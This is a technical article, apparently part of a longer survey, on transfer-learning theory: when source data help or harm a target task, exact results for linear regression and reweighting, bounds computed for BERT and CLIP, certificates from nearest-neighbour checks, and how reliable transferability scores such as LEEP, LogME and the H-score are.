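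Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an exact condition, which also holds for some classification problems, such as noiseless labels that change at a single threshold on a line. When the moduli agree, more source data stop helping once target data alone bring the excess risk below that of every source-optimal predictor. The extra source data can even do harm by drawing the learner towards a worse predictor.

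### Which procedures reach these rates

Someone who knew the modulus could choose the better data set. In practice nobody knows it, and several common ways of using both data sets do worse than this choice would.

The simplest way to use both source and target examples is to pool them. If every source label is wrong and every target label is right, pooling predicts wrongly whenever source examples outnumber target examples, while learning from the target examples alone makes no errors.

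Another common method trains one predictor on each data set and keeps the one that does better on held-out target labels. This protects against a terrible source, but it can also discard a good source predictor. Suppose there is a single input, whose label is 1 with probability 0.55 on both tasks. With unlimited source data, the source predictor correctly predicts 1. With 25 target labels for training and 25 for validation, the majority label is 0 in both samples about 9% of the time, and the method then rejects the source predictor. In general, its error can be of order 1/√n_Q, no matter how much source data there is.

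A more cautious rule keeps the source predictor unless it does clearly worse on the target sample. It performs as well as the better of source-only and target-only learning, up to constants. However, it tests only one source predictor, so if source training happened to pick the spurious feature, the rule would discard the source altogether instead of testing another predictor that does well on the source.

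Picking the predictor with the lowest target error from among those with low source error works well when the tasks share a best predictor. Otherwise, the restriction to low source error may exclude every good target predictor. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this method fine-tuning, but they compare it to freezing the lower layers of a network, so it corresponds to two-stage training.

Their own procedure reaches the rate of the strong modulus without knowing how the tasks are related. It collects all predictors whose error on the target sample is close to the lowest, and does the same for the source. It returns a predictor that is in both sets if there is one, and otherwise the predictor in the target set with the lowest source error. In the example with one input, 25 target labels leave both predictions in the target set, so the source sample determines which one it returns.

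For linear regression, this is a convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. For a large network, nobody can list all the predictors with nearly minimal error. *Mixed-Sample SGD* (2025) analyses a method that needs less computation, stochastic gradient descent on examples from both tasks, and derives transfer guarantees for smooth and strongly convex losses. These assumptions also exclude most neural networks.

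The guarantees become weaker when the learner must also choose the class of predictors, for example the width of a network. Hanneke and colleagues show that source and target can be close for one width and far apart for another, and that the distance can grow or shrink as the width increases. If these distances were known, the learner could pick the best width for transfer. Without them, no procedure can in general guarantee a faster rate than that of the smallest class containing a best source predictor, which can be arbitrarily slower than the rate achievable with known distances.

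### Exact results for linear regression

A result that holds only up to constants is not precise enough to show whether a particular source will help by 30% or hurt slightly. Several papers from 2026 give more precise results in simpler settings.

Liu and colleagues have an exact formula for the error of linear regression when auxiliary labels get a chosen weight. Let V be the average excess risk of target-only learning, and let f be that of a learner that uses the auxiliary labels alone. With one auxiliary task, their result implies that the best weight is V/f, relative to a weight of 1 for the target, and that the excess risk is then

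Vf / (V + f).

This is always lower than both V and f, but at least half the smaller of the two. The constant that the general theory leaves open is therefore at most 2 here.

The next table uses 10 input dimensions, a noise variance of 1 on both tasks, and a mean squared difference of 0.27 between their true predictions. Both tasks have labels for the same inputs.

| Labelled inputs | Target-only learning | Auxiliary weight 1 | Best auxiliary weight |
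|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 (weight 0.65) |
| 1,011 | 0.0100 | 0.0725 | 0.0097 (weight 0.036) |

With 31 inputs, almost any sensible weight helps. With 1,011 inputs, equal weights multiply the excess risk by seven, and the best weight reduces it by only 3%. In this setting, a small enough positive weight helps for any auxiliary task, so negative transfer always comes from giving the auxiliary task too much weight.

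The best weight depends on the true weights and noise levels, which are unknown. Liu and colleagues prove that substituting estimates for them gives the right answer as the data grow, but the estimates are rough when there are few target labels, which is when the source matters most.

*Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) studies a learner that first estimates weights on the source and then uses them in the target regression. In the paper's numerical examples, this learner's advantage over learning from the target alone shrinks or disappears when the tasks differ too much or the source estimate is too imprecise.

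### Reweighting can change the problem

In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) study a learner trained on a weighted mixture of source and target examples. They assign each task a "vote" at every input. The vote's sign is the more likely label, and its size depends on how common the input is and how unequal the label probabilities are. If the target's vote is 0.2 and the source's is −0.3, the mixture favours the wrong label for the target once the source has more than 40% of the weight.

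If the source's vote is everywhere opposite to the target's and half as strong, the threshold is two thirds. Pooling then reverses every prediction when there are more than twice as many source examples as target examples.

The source can do harm even before it reverses any prediction. Chen and Feng compute the largest excess target risk that a given excess risk on the mixture allows, which is the exact counterpart of the weak modulus for a mixture. They measure both risks by the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. With equal weights, an excess of 0.05 on the mixture allows at most 0.025 on the target if the source favours the same labels three times as strongly as the target does. It allows as much as 0.20 if the source is the one with the opposing half-strength vote. Both mixtures have the same best classifier as the target, but when votes nearly cancel, mistakes that add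 little risk on the mixture can add a lot on the target.

Chen and Feng also work out how much a source can be worth when its decision boundary is tilted relative to the target's. Describe the target by a unit vector and the source by another vector. Let s be the length of the source vector's component along the target's direction, assuming it points the same way, and let τ be the length of the remaining component. Up to constants, m source examples are then worth

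s² / (1/m + τ²)

target examples to the best possible learner. For unit vectors 30° apart, s² = 0.75 and τ² = 0.25, so even unlimited source data are worth only about 3 target examples. At 5.7° the limit is about 99, and the first hundred source examples already provide half of that. Beyond this point, more source data describe the source more precisely but add little information about the target.

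Their selection method comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate without knowing s or τ. It trains a candidate classifier on both data sets, checks it against separate target labels, and uses target-only training instead if the check fails. For any source, its rate is worse than the target-only rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

Even ideal weights cannot correct for every source. If source labels are systematically reversed, training on the flipped labels gives an accurate target classifier. Chen and Feng prove that support vector machines that keep the original labels and give them non-negative weights can have an exponentially larger worst-case risk than a learner without these restrictions. A frozen representation with a new head avoids this problem because the head can change the sign.

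### Choosing which source to use

With many candidate sources, the risk of negative transfer depends on how often the learner picks a bad one. Lad and Hao (2026) model this with linear regression in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*. A retriever picks one of several candidate data sets, and the learner fits a single model to the retrieved data and the target data together. One of the candidates comes from the target task, and the retriever fails if it picks any other.

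Suppose there are m target examples, n retrieved examples and d input dimensions, and the noise has variance σ². If retrieval fails with probability p, the average excess risk is at least

σ²d / (m + n − d − 1) + p · (n / (m + n))² · Δ²,

where Δ is the distance from the target's weights to those of the nearest wrong task. An upper bound has the same form but larger constants and the distance to the farthest wrong task.

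With d = 10, σ² = 1, Δ² = 0.27 and 1,011 target examples, target-only learning has an excess risk of 0.010. Retrieving 1,000 examples can improve on this only if retrieval fails less than about 7.5% of the time. With 31 target examples, the lower bound would stay well below the target-only risk of 0.50 even if retrieval always failed.

Lad and Hao show that the failure probability falls exponentially as tasks move further apart relative to the noise, except for a small remainder that depends on the dimension. Very different tasks are therefore easy to avoid, and picking a very similar one by mistake does little harm, so the most harmful mistakes probably involve tasks in between. The paper also gives a sufficient condition for retrieval to beat both target-only training and training on everything, but the condition contains unspecified constants, so it does not provide a numerical threshold.

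### What the moduli leave out

Both moduli compare whole predictors, so they miss the benefit of a shared low-dimensional structure, as Hanneke and Kpotufe acknowledge. Such a structure can make the target easier to learn even if no good source predictor does well on it.

In the extreme case of a target at 180° from the source, the weak modulus is at least 4, so the source looks useless, even though the task distance is 0 and the target needs only a new head. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the bound applies to a learner that knows only the modulus, and knowing that the tasks share a representation is additional information.

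Liu and colleagues study this situation in linear networks that learn K auxiliary tasks and the main task together, with q shared features and a separate head for each task. If q is at least K + 1, the network can fit every task separately, so the best solution for the main task is the same as without the auxiliary data, and nothing transfers. Sharing helps only if the network is narrow enough to force the tasks to use common features.

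For narrower networks, the paper derives an upper bound on the main task's error. This bound can fall below the exact error of target-only learning when q features capture nearly all the tasks' weight vectors and the shared signal is much stronger than the label noise. In a simulation with one auxiliary task and one shared feature, the bound fell below the target-only error as the signal grew stronger, and the network's actual error was lower still. However, the theorem requires the signal to exceed the noise for every possible draw of the data. The paper assumes Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so strictly speaking the condition never holds.

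## What the bounds say when computed for real models

On the circle, we could compute every term of a bound exactly. For a real network, we have to get the terms from parameter counts, sample sizes and measurements on trained models. Most bounds that start from a source task are then vacuous, and the tight bounds come from measuring error on the target task.

### The theorem at the size of BERT

In the theorem for learned weights, the bound is the sum of a head term, a representation term and the task distance. The BERT experiments of Chen and colleagues used a model with about 110 million parameters and three sources of about 9,000 sentences each. If every parameter adds one unit of complexity, the ratio of complexity to source data is 110,000,000/27,000, or about 4,100. The representation term is the square root of this ratio for ρ = 1, which is 64, and the fourth root for ρ = 2, which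 is 8. The larger exponent looks better here only because the fourth root of a number above 1 is smaller than its square root. With the unequal weights learned for named entity recognition, the factor κ raises these values to about 1,500 and 38.

The bound is above 1 whatever the tasks are, and the loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. The task distance is also at most 1, which is too small to visibly change the total.

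Even the head term is too large. BERT turns each word into 768 features, so a linear head for two labels has at least 768 weights. With 500 target sentences, the term is √(768/500) ≈ 1.2.

This count is crude, partly because it counts sentences when the tasks label individual words. At 25 words per sentence, the sources contain 675,000 labelled words, which lowers the representation term for ρ = 1 from 64 to 13. But words in the same sentence are not independent, so 13 is too optimistic.

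The other omission, the starting point of training, probably matters more. The theorem allows training to pick any representation in the class, but BERT starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language, and a short training run may not move them far. The networks it can reach from those weights could form a much simpler class. The complexity of that class would have to be about 270 for ρ = 1, or about 3 for ρ = 2, to bring the representation term down to 0.1 with 27,000 examples. If the complexity is instead the full parameter count, reaching 0.1 would take 11 billion source sentences for ρ = 1 and 1.1 trillion for ρ = 2.

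By the same count, the bound for target-only learning with 500 sentences is about 470, seven times the representation term. This factor depends only on the number of sentences and would be the same if the source labels were random, so it is not an argument for transfer.

### Task-relatedness

Bounds based on how the trained features behave don't depend on parameter counts. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2023) gives such a bound for a frozen encoder with a linear head. It bounds the target risk of the best head, where the loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label.

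Mehra and colleagues' bound uses a reference task in place of the source task, because outsiders usually can't get the training data for a model like CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of images and captions. The reference task can be any task with available labels and at least as many classes as the target, such as part of ImageNet.

They transform the reference task in three steps to make it resemble the target. They change how common each class is, assign target labels to the reference classes, and apply an invertible linear map to the features. The target loss is then at most

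(reweighted reference loss) + (label mismatch) + τ · (Wasserstein distance).

The sum of these three terms is called task-relatedness, and smaller values mean more closely related tasks.

The proof of the bound applies the same three steps to the head trained on the reference task, which gives a head for the target. The best target head does at least as well. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the transformed reference features must move to match the target features of the same class. If the loss changes by at most τ per unit of distance, replacing target features with transformed reference features changes the loss by at most τ times the Wasserstein distance. The linear map adds nothing to the bound, because the head can undo it. The label mismatch is the uncertainty about the target label once the reference class is known. It is 0 if each reference class corresponds to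 one target class, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if each splits evenly between two.

In most of their experiments, Mehra and colleagues pick as many reference classes as the target has, pair them with the target classes at random and learn only the linear map, which makes the label mismatch 0 by construction. Random pairing makes little difference to the bound. For two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, pairing each digit with itself instead of at random lowered the bound by only 0.10 in one direction and 0.17 in the other. This may be because a linear map in hundreds of dimensions can move ten class centres almost anywhere. That flexibility also means that the measure depends less on what the classes have in common than on how well the encoder separates them.

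The next table compares some of the bounds with the actual target loss and with the loss from giving every class the same probability. The first two encoders are small networks trained on the reference task. DistilRoBERTa, a compact language model, was fine-tuned on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic. Its target tasks are news topics (AG News), film reviews (SST-5) and customer reviews (Yelp-5).

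| Encoder | Reference | Target | Bound | Actual loss | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | MNIST | USPS | 2.80 | 1.23 | 2.30 |
| Small network | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 3.76 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CLIP | MNIST | USPS | 2.46 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on MNIST | MNIST | USPS | 2.03 | 1.88 | 2.30 |
| DistilRoBERTa | DBPedia | AG News | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| DistilRoBERTa | DBPedia | SST-5 | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.61 |
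| DistilRoBERTa | DBPedia | Yelp-5 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.61 |

The six bounds for the small networks range from 2.80 to 3.76, and all are vacuous. When Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP on a reference task, the four bounds they computed fell to between 2.03 and 2.27, just under the loss of 2.30 from guessing.

The gap between bound and loss is small for the language model (0.10 to 0.25), as Mehra and colleagues say, but a small gap is easy to get by choosing a small τ. To satisfy the bound's assumption, they penalise heads whose loss changes quickly with the features, using τ = 0.02 in the language experiments and 0.2 for the digits. A smaller τ shrinks the Wasserstein term, but it also forces the head to predict similar probabilities for all inputs, which raises the actual loss. At τ = 0, the head ignores its input. If the classes are equally common, the bound and the loss then both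 equal the guessing loss, so the gap is 0 and the bound is uninformative. For AG News, the gap of 0.25 is larger than the 0.21 difference between the actual loss and the guessing loss.

The restriction on heads also explains how CLIP can have a loss of 2.02 on a task as easy as recognizing handwritten digits. If a head always gives the correct digit a probability of 0.13 and each of the others just under 0.10, it classifies every image correctly but has a loss of 2.04.

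None of the bounds in the table guarantees any accuracy. When a prediction is wrong, the model assigned the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69, and dividing any bound in the table by 0.69 gives a number above 1.

These numbers are also estimates of the bound, not guarantees. The theorem applies to exact distributions, while the computation matches features in batches of one or two thousand and doesn't account for sampling error.

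Task-relatedness is better at ordering tasks. Across the six pairs with small networks, its correlation with the actual loss is 0.89. The closest pair by this measure, MNIST and USPS, has the second-lowest loss.

### Feature overlap and task complexity

In *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, Gao (2026) argues that transfer can work much better for some tasks than for others at a similar distance from the source, and proposes two other quantities.

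The feature overlap rate (FOR) is the average share of a target feature vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the source features. It is 1 if the target uses no new directions. The effective task complexity (ETC) treats the target as a mixture of hidden subtasks and takes the entropy of their proportions, so it is 0 for a single task and ln K for K equally common subtasks. The claimed bound on target risk is

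source risk + α · (1 − FOR) + β · ETC + (a term for sampling error).

The proof does not support this. Its argument about feature vectors leads to √(1 − FOR), but Gao replaces it with the smaller 1 − FOR. For the highest overlap in the experiments, 0.78, the two values are 0.47 and 0.22. The square-root version is therefore looser, although Gao calls it tighter. Gao also adds the complexity term as a heuristic, without deriving it.

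A more basic problem, shared by divergences between inputs, is that neither FOR nor ETC depends on how the source and target labels are related. On the circle, FOR is 1 at every angle, and ETC is 0 if the target has no subtasks. With enough source data, the bound then reduces to the source risk, even for a target at 180°, where the source predictor gets every sign wrong.

Gao does not compute a value for the bound, but tests whether the two quantities track transfer. The experiments fine-tune BERT on one language task and apply it to another without further training, for six pairs of tasks. The clearest case has one target, deciding whether two news sentences are paraphrases, and two sources:

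| Source task | KL divergence | MMD | Wasserstein | FOR | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate questions | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 20.9% |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 28.2% |

KL divergence compares probabilities, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares averages of functions of the data. The divergences are nearly equal, but the error differs by 7 points. We would expect this if the labels matter, since spotting duplicate questions is also a paraphrase task.

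Across all six pairs, however, the advantage of the new quantities is less clear than Gao claims. The paper reports that FOR alone explains 71% of the variation in target risk, ETC 63% and the Wasserstein distance only 9%. Recomputing these figures from the values printed for the six pairs gives 94%, 96% and 92%, so the Wasserstein distance does almost as well as FOR. KL divergence and MMD do explain much less, 14% and 35%.

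Some of the complexity values are also impossible. Gao estimates ETC by sorting the target's features into as many clusters as there are labels. With two clusters, the entropy is at most 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, but the paper gives values of up to 1.18 for pairs whose target has two labels. The target risk mixes two scales, because for one target it is 1 minus a correlation instead of an error rate.

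The larger version of BERT had 2 to 4 points lower target risk on every pair. Gao's theory explains this by assuming that both penalties shrink as model size increases, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that a larger model is better at most language tasks.

### Certifying the transferred features directly

Tight bounds are possible if we drop the source from the calculation. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a frozen encoder and split the labelled target examples into a reference set (80%) and an evaluation set (20%). They classify a new input by a majority vote among the labels of the k reference examples with the most similar features. This k-nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. Once the reference set is fixed, the evaluation set is a fresh sample, so the classifier's error on it is an average of independent outcomes.

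The certificate turns that average into an upper limit on the true error. For two error rates q and p, define

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is 0 when they are equal and grows as they separate. If the measured error is R̂ on n evaluation examples, the bound is the largest p for which

kl(R̂‖p) ≤ [ln(7/0.05) + ln(n + 1)] / n.

The 7 is there because Göring and colleagues try seven values of k and report the best, and 0.05 is the allowed probability of failure.

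We can check one of the reported bounds. DINOv2-L/14, a vision model trained on images without labels, has a measured error of 20.9% on 10,000 ImageNet evaluation images. The right side of the inequality is (4.94 + 9.21)/10,000 = 0.00142. The left side is 0.00139 at p = 0.231 and 0.00152 at p = 0.232, so the two sides are equal just above p = 0.231. The bound is therefore 23.1%, which matches the reported value.

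The table gives the measured error and then the bound, both in percent, for four of their encoders. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set with the same classes.

| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L/14 | 0.9 / 1.4 | 10.4 / 12.1 | 20.9 / 23.1 | 37.5 / 43.0 |
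| ResNet-50 | 12.1 / 13.9 | 36.7 / 39.3 | 26.5 / 28.9 | 49.4 / 55.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 18.0 / 20.1 | 43.6 / 46.2 | 44.1 / 46.8 | 70.2 / 75.1 |
| ResNet-18, random weights | 63.3 / 65.8 | 87.8 / 89.5 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 99.5 / 99.9 |

The formula does not include the network's size. A version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters has a bound of 23.5% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 304-million-parameter version in the table. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, the same increase in parameters would nearly double the representation term for ρ = 1.

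Even the untrained network has a non-vacuous bound on ImageNet. Guessing among the thousand classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so a bound can be very loose and still be non-vacuous.

A more demanding test is to beat target-only learning. The best network that Göring and colleagues trained from scratch had a test error of 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and 19.4% on CIFAR-100. The certified limits for DINOv2-L/14, 1.4% and 12.1%, are well below that, so the certificate verifies that transfer helped. For the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the frozen features do worse than training from scratch on both collections. (Fine-tuning the ResNet could reverse this result, but the certificate for frozen features does not cover fine-tuning.)

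### Why the gap is wider on ImageNet-V2

The gap between error and bound is about 2 points on ImageNet but 5.5 on ImageNet-V2. V2's smaller evaluation set is a simpler explanation for the larger gap than the one Göring and colleagues give, that V2 is a harder setting. V2 has only 10,000 images, so the 20% used for evaluation is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for ImageNet. With n = 2,000 and an error of 37.5%, the formula gives a bound of 43.0%, which is the reported value. With n = 10,000 and the same error, the bound would be 40.1%, a gap of 2.6 points. ResNet-18 has about the same gap on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 at similar error rates.

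The higher error on V2 may also be partly due to having fewer reference images. V2 provides about 8 per class, compared with about 40 from ImageNet's validation set, so a new image has fewer good neighbours. These results do not certify transfer from ImageNet to V2 in the usual sense, because the reference images and their labels also come from V2.

The bounds could be slightly tighter still, because a standard inequality for averages of independent outcomes gives a one-sided limit without the ln(n + 1) term. Without that term, the ImageNet bound would be 22.2% and the V2 bound 40.9%.

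### Verifying transfer without predicting it

The certificate is computed by counting mistakes on labelled target examples, and the source task affects it only through the features. It includes neither the source risk nor a distance between the tasks. It can therefore confirm that a representation has transferred, but it can't predict whether one will transfer to a task without labels.

It also assumes that the encoder is independent of the target sample. If a model was pretrained on a very large collection of web images, it may be hard to rule out that the collection included some of the evaluation images.

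The certificate needs many labels. On ImageNet, it uses 40,000 for reference and 10,000 for evaluation. With 200 evaluation labels and two mistakes, the measured error would be 1%, but the bound would be about 8%. Comparing encoders on the same labels barely loosens the bound. To pick the best of eight encoders after seeing the results, we replace 7 with 56 in the formula, which raises the ImageNet bound from 23.1% to 23.3%.

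Göring and colleagues have another certificate for a network trained on the target task itself, which could also cover fine-tuning. They divide the target data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. The bound adds upper limits on three rates:

- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the part left out;
- how often it disagrees with the network trained without that part;
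- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on everything, measured on unlabelled inputs.

If none of these things happens on an input, the final network is right.

For the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the bound is 12.4%, while the test error is 4.3%. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound is 99.3% and the test error is 37.1%. With 10,000 labelled test images, the one-sided inequality directly bounds the first network's error at 4.8%. The less direct bound is therefore useful mainly when no labels can be spared for a test set.

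### Scores that only rank

Transferability scores rank pretrained models in minutes, whereas fine-tuning a single model on a single task can take almost a day, according to a figure that Mehra and colleagues cite. Three of the best-known scores use target labels but no source data:

- LEEP runs the source model, including its original head, on the target inputs. It records which target labels tend to go with which source classes, predicts the target labels from these frequencies, and takes the average log-probability of the correct label. If the source model calls most of the target's cats tabbies and hardly any of its dogs, the score is high.
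- The H-score measures how much of the variation in the features comes from differences between the target classes.
- LogME is the probability of the target labels averaged over many possible linear heads, on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over heads, instead of picking the best one, guards against overfitting.

The H-score is closely related to the best-head risk. On the circle, where the label is a number, the corresponding quantity is cos²(θ − α), which is 1 minus the best-head risk. The H-score and LogME apply directly to an encoder like DINOv2 that learned without labels, but LEEP does not, because it needs a source model with a classification head.

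None of the three scores is a bound, and a single value means little by itself. Mehra and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from a LogME score of 1 whether transfer will be good or bad. Comparing scores across tasks can also mislead. For the same pretrained model, LogME has been higher for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, although transfer to CIFAR-10 works better.

How well each score predicts accuracy within a single task depends on the task. Mehra and colleagues computed the correlation between each score and accuracy after full fine-tuning, across five ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. The last column uses a faster version of task-relatedness that compares means and covariances instead of computing the Wasserstein distance. The signs in that column are reversed, so 1 is ideal in every column.

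| Target | LEEP | LogME | H-score | Task-relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Textures | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Aircraft models | 0.92 | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0.72 |

On the aircraft data, LogME and the H-score tended to score the worse models higher. LEEP has the highest average correlation, 0.90 compared with 0.82 for task-relatedness. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

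An advantage of task-relatedness is that it doesn't need target labels, because the transformed reference head can predict them. Using predicted labels hardly changes the correlation on the cat and dog dataset, and lowers it only from 0.97 to 0.91 on the texture dataset. On the aircraft dataset, the correlation drops from 0.72 to 0.16. The predicted labels are less reliable when the target task differs from the reference task.

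Some of the unreliability comes from computing the H-score on too few examples. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, found that the score can then be about 75 times too large. Computing it requires inverting the covariance matrix of the features, and networks often have more features than the target has examples. When they do, some linear rule fits the sample perfectly, and the H-score reaches its maximum, the number of classes minus 1, even if the features are pure noise.

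Ibrahim and colleagues fix this by pulling the estimated covariances towards a simple matrix with equal variances and no correlations. In about 164,000 fine-tuning runs with image and graph networks, this raised the H-score's correlation with accuracy by up to 0.8 and made it competitive with LogME. Several newer scores had used the uncorrected H-score as a baseline, so part of their apparent advantage came from its poor covariance estimates.

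LEEP tends to be lower for targets with more classes, even if transfer to them is no harder. This is because LEEP is a log-probability, and random guessing scores −0.69 with two classes and −4.6 with a hundred. The score also shifts when some classes are much more common than others. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend comparing target tasks by accuracy relative to a baseline instead of raw accuracy. Neither effect changes the choice between models for a single target, since the classes are the same for every candidate.

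The 2025 survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* reports little consensus on which score is most reliable, with studies in different settings reaching conflicting conclusions. It cites an evaluation over hundreds of thousands of transfers in which small changes to the source models, the data sets or even the way of measuring success changed the ranking of the scores.

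A transferability score such as the H-score or LogME can rank a library of models with some confidence only if someone has tested it on similar models and tasks. Where target labels are available, the nearest-neighbour check is an alternative that uses the same features and labels and also gives an error rate with a guarantee. That guarantee applies only to frozen features, so the encoder with the lowest nearest-neighbour error may not be the best after fine-tuning.
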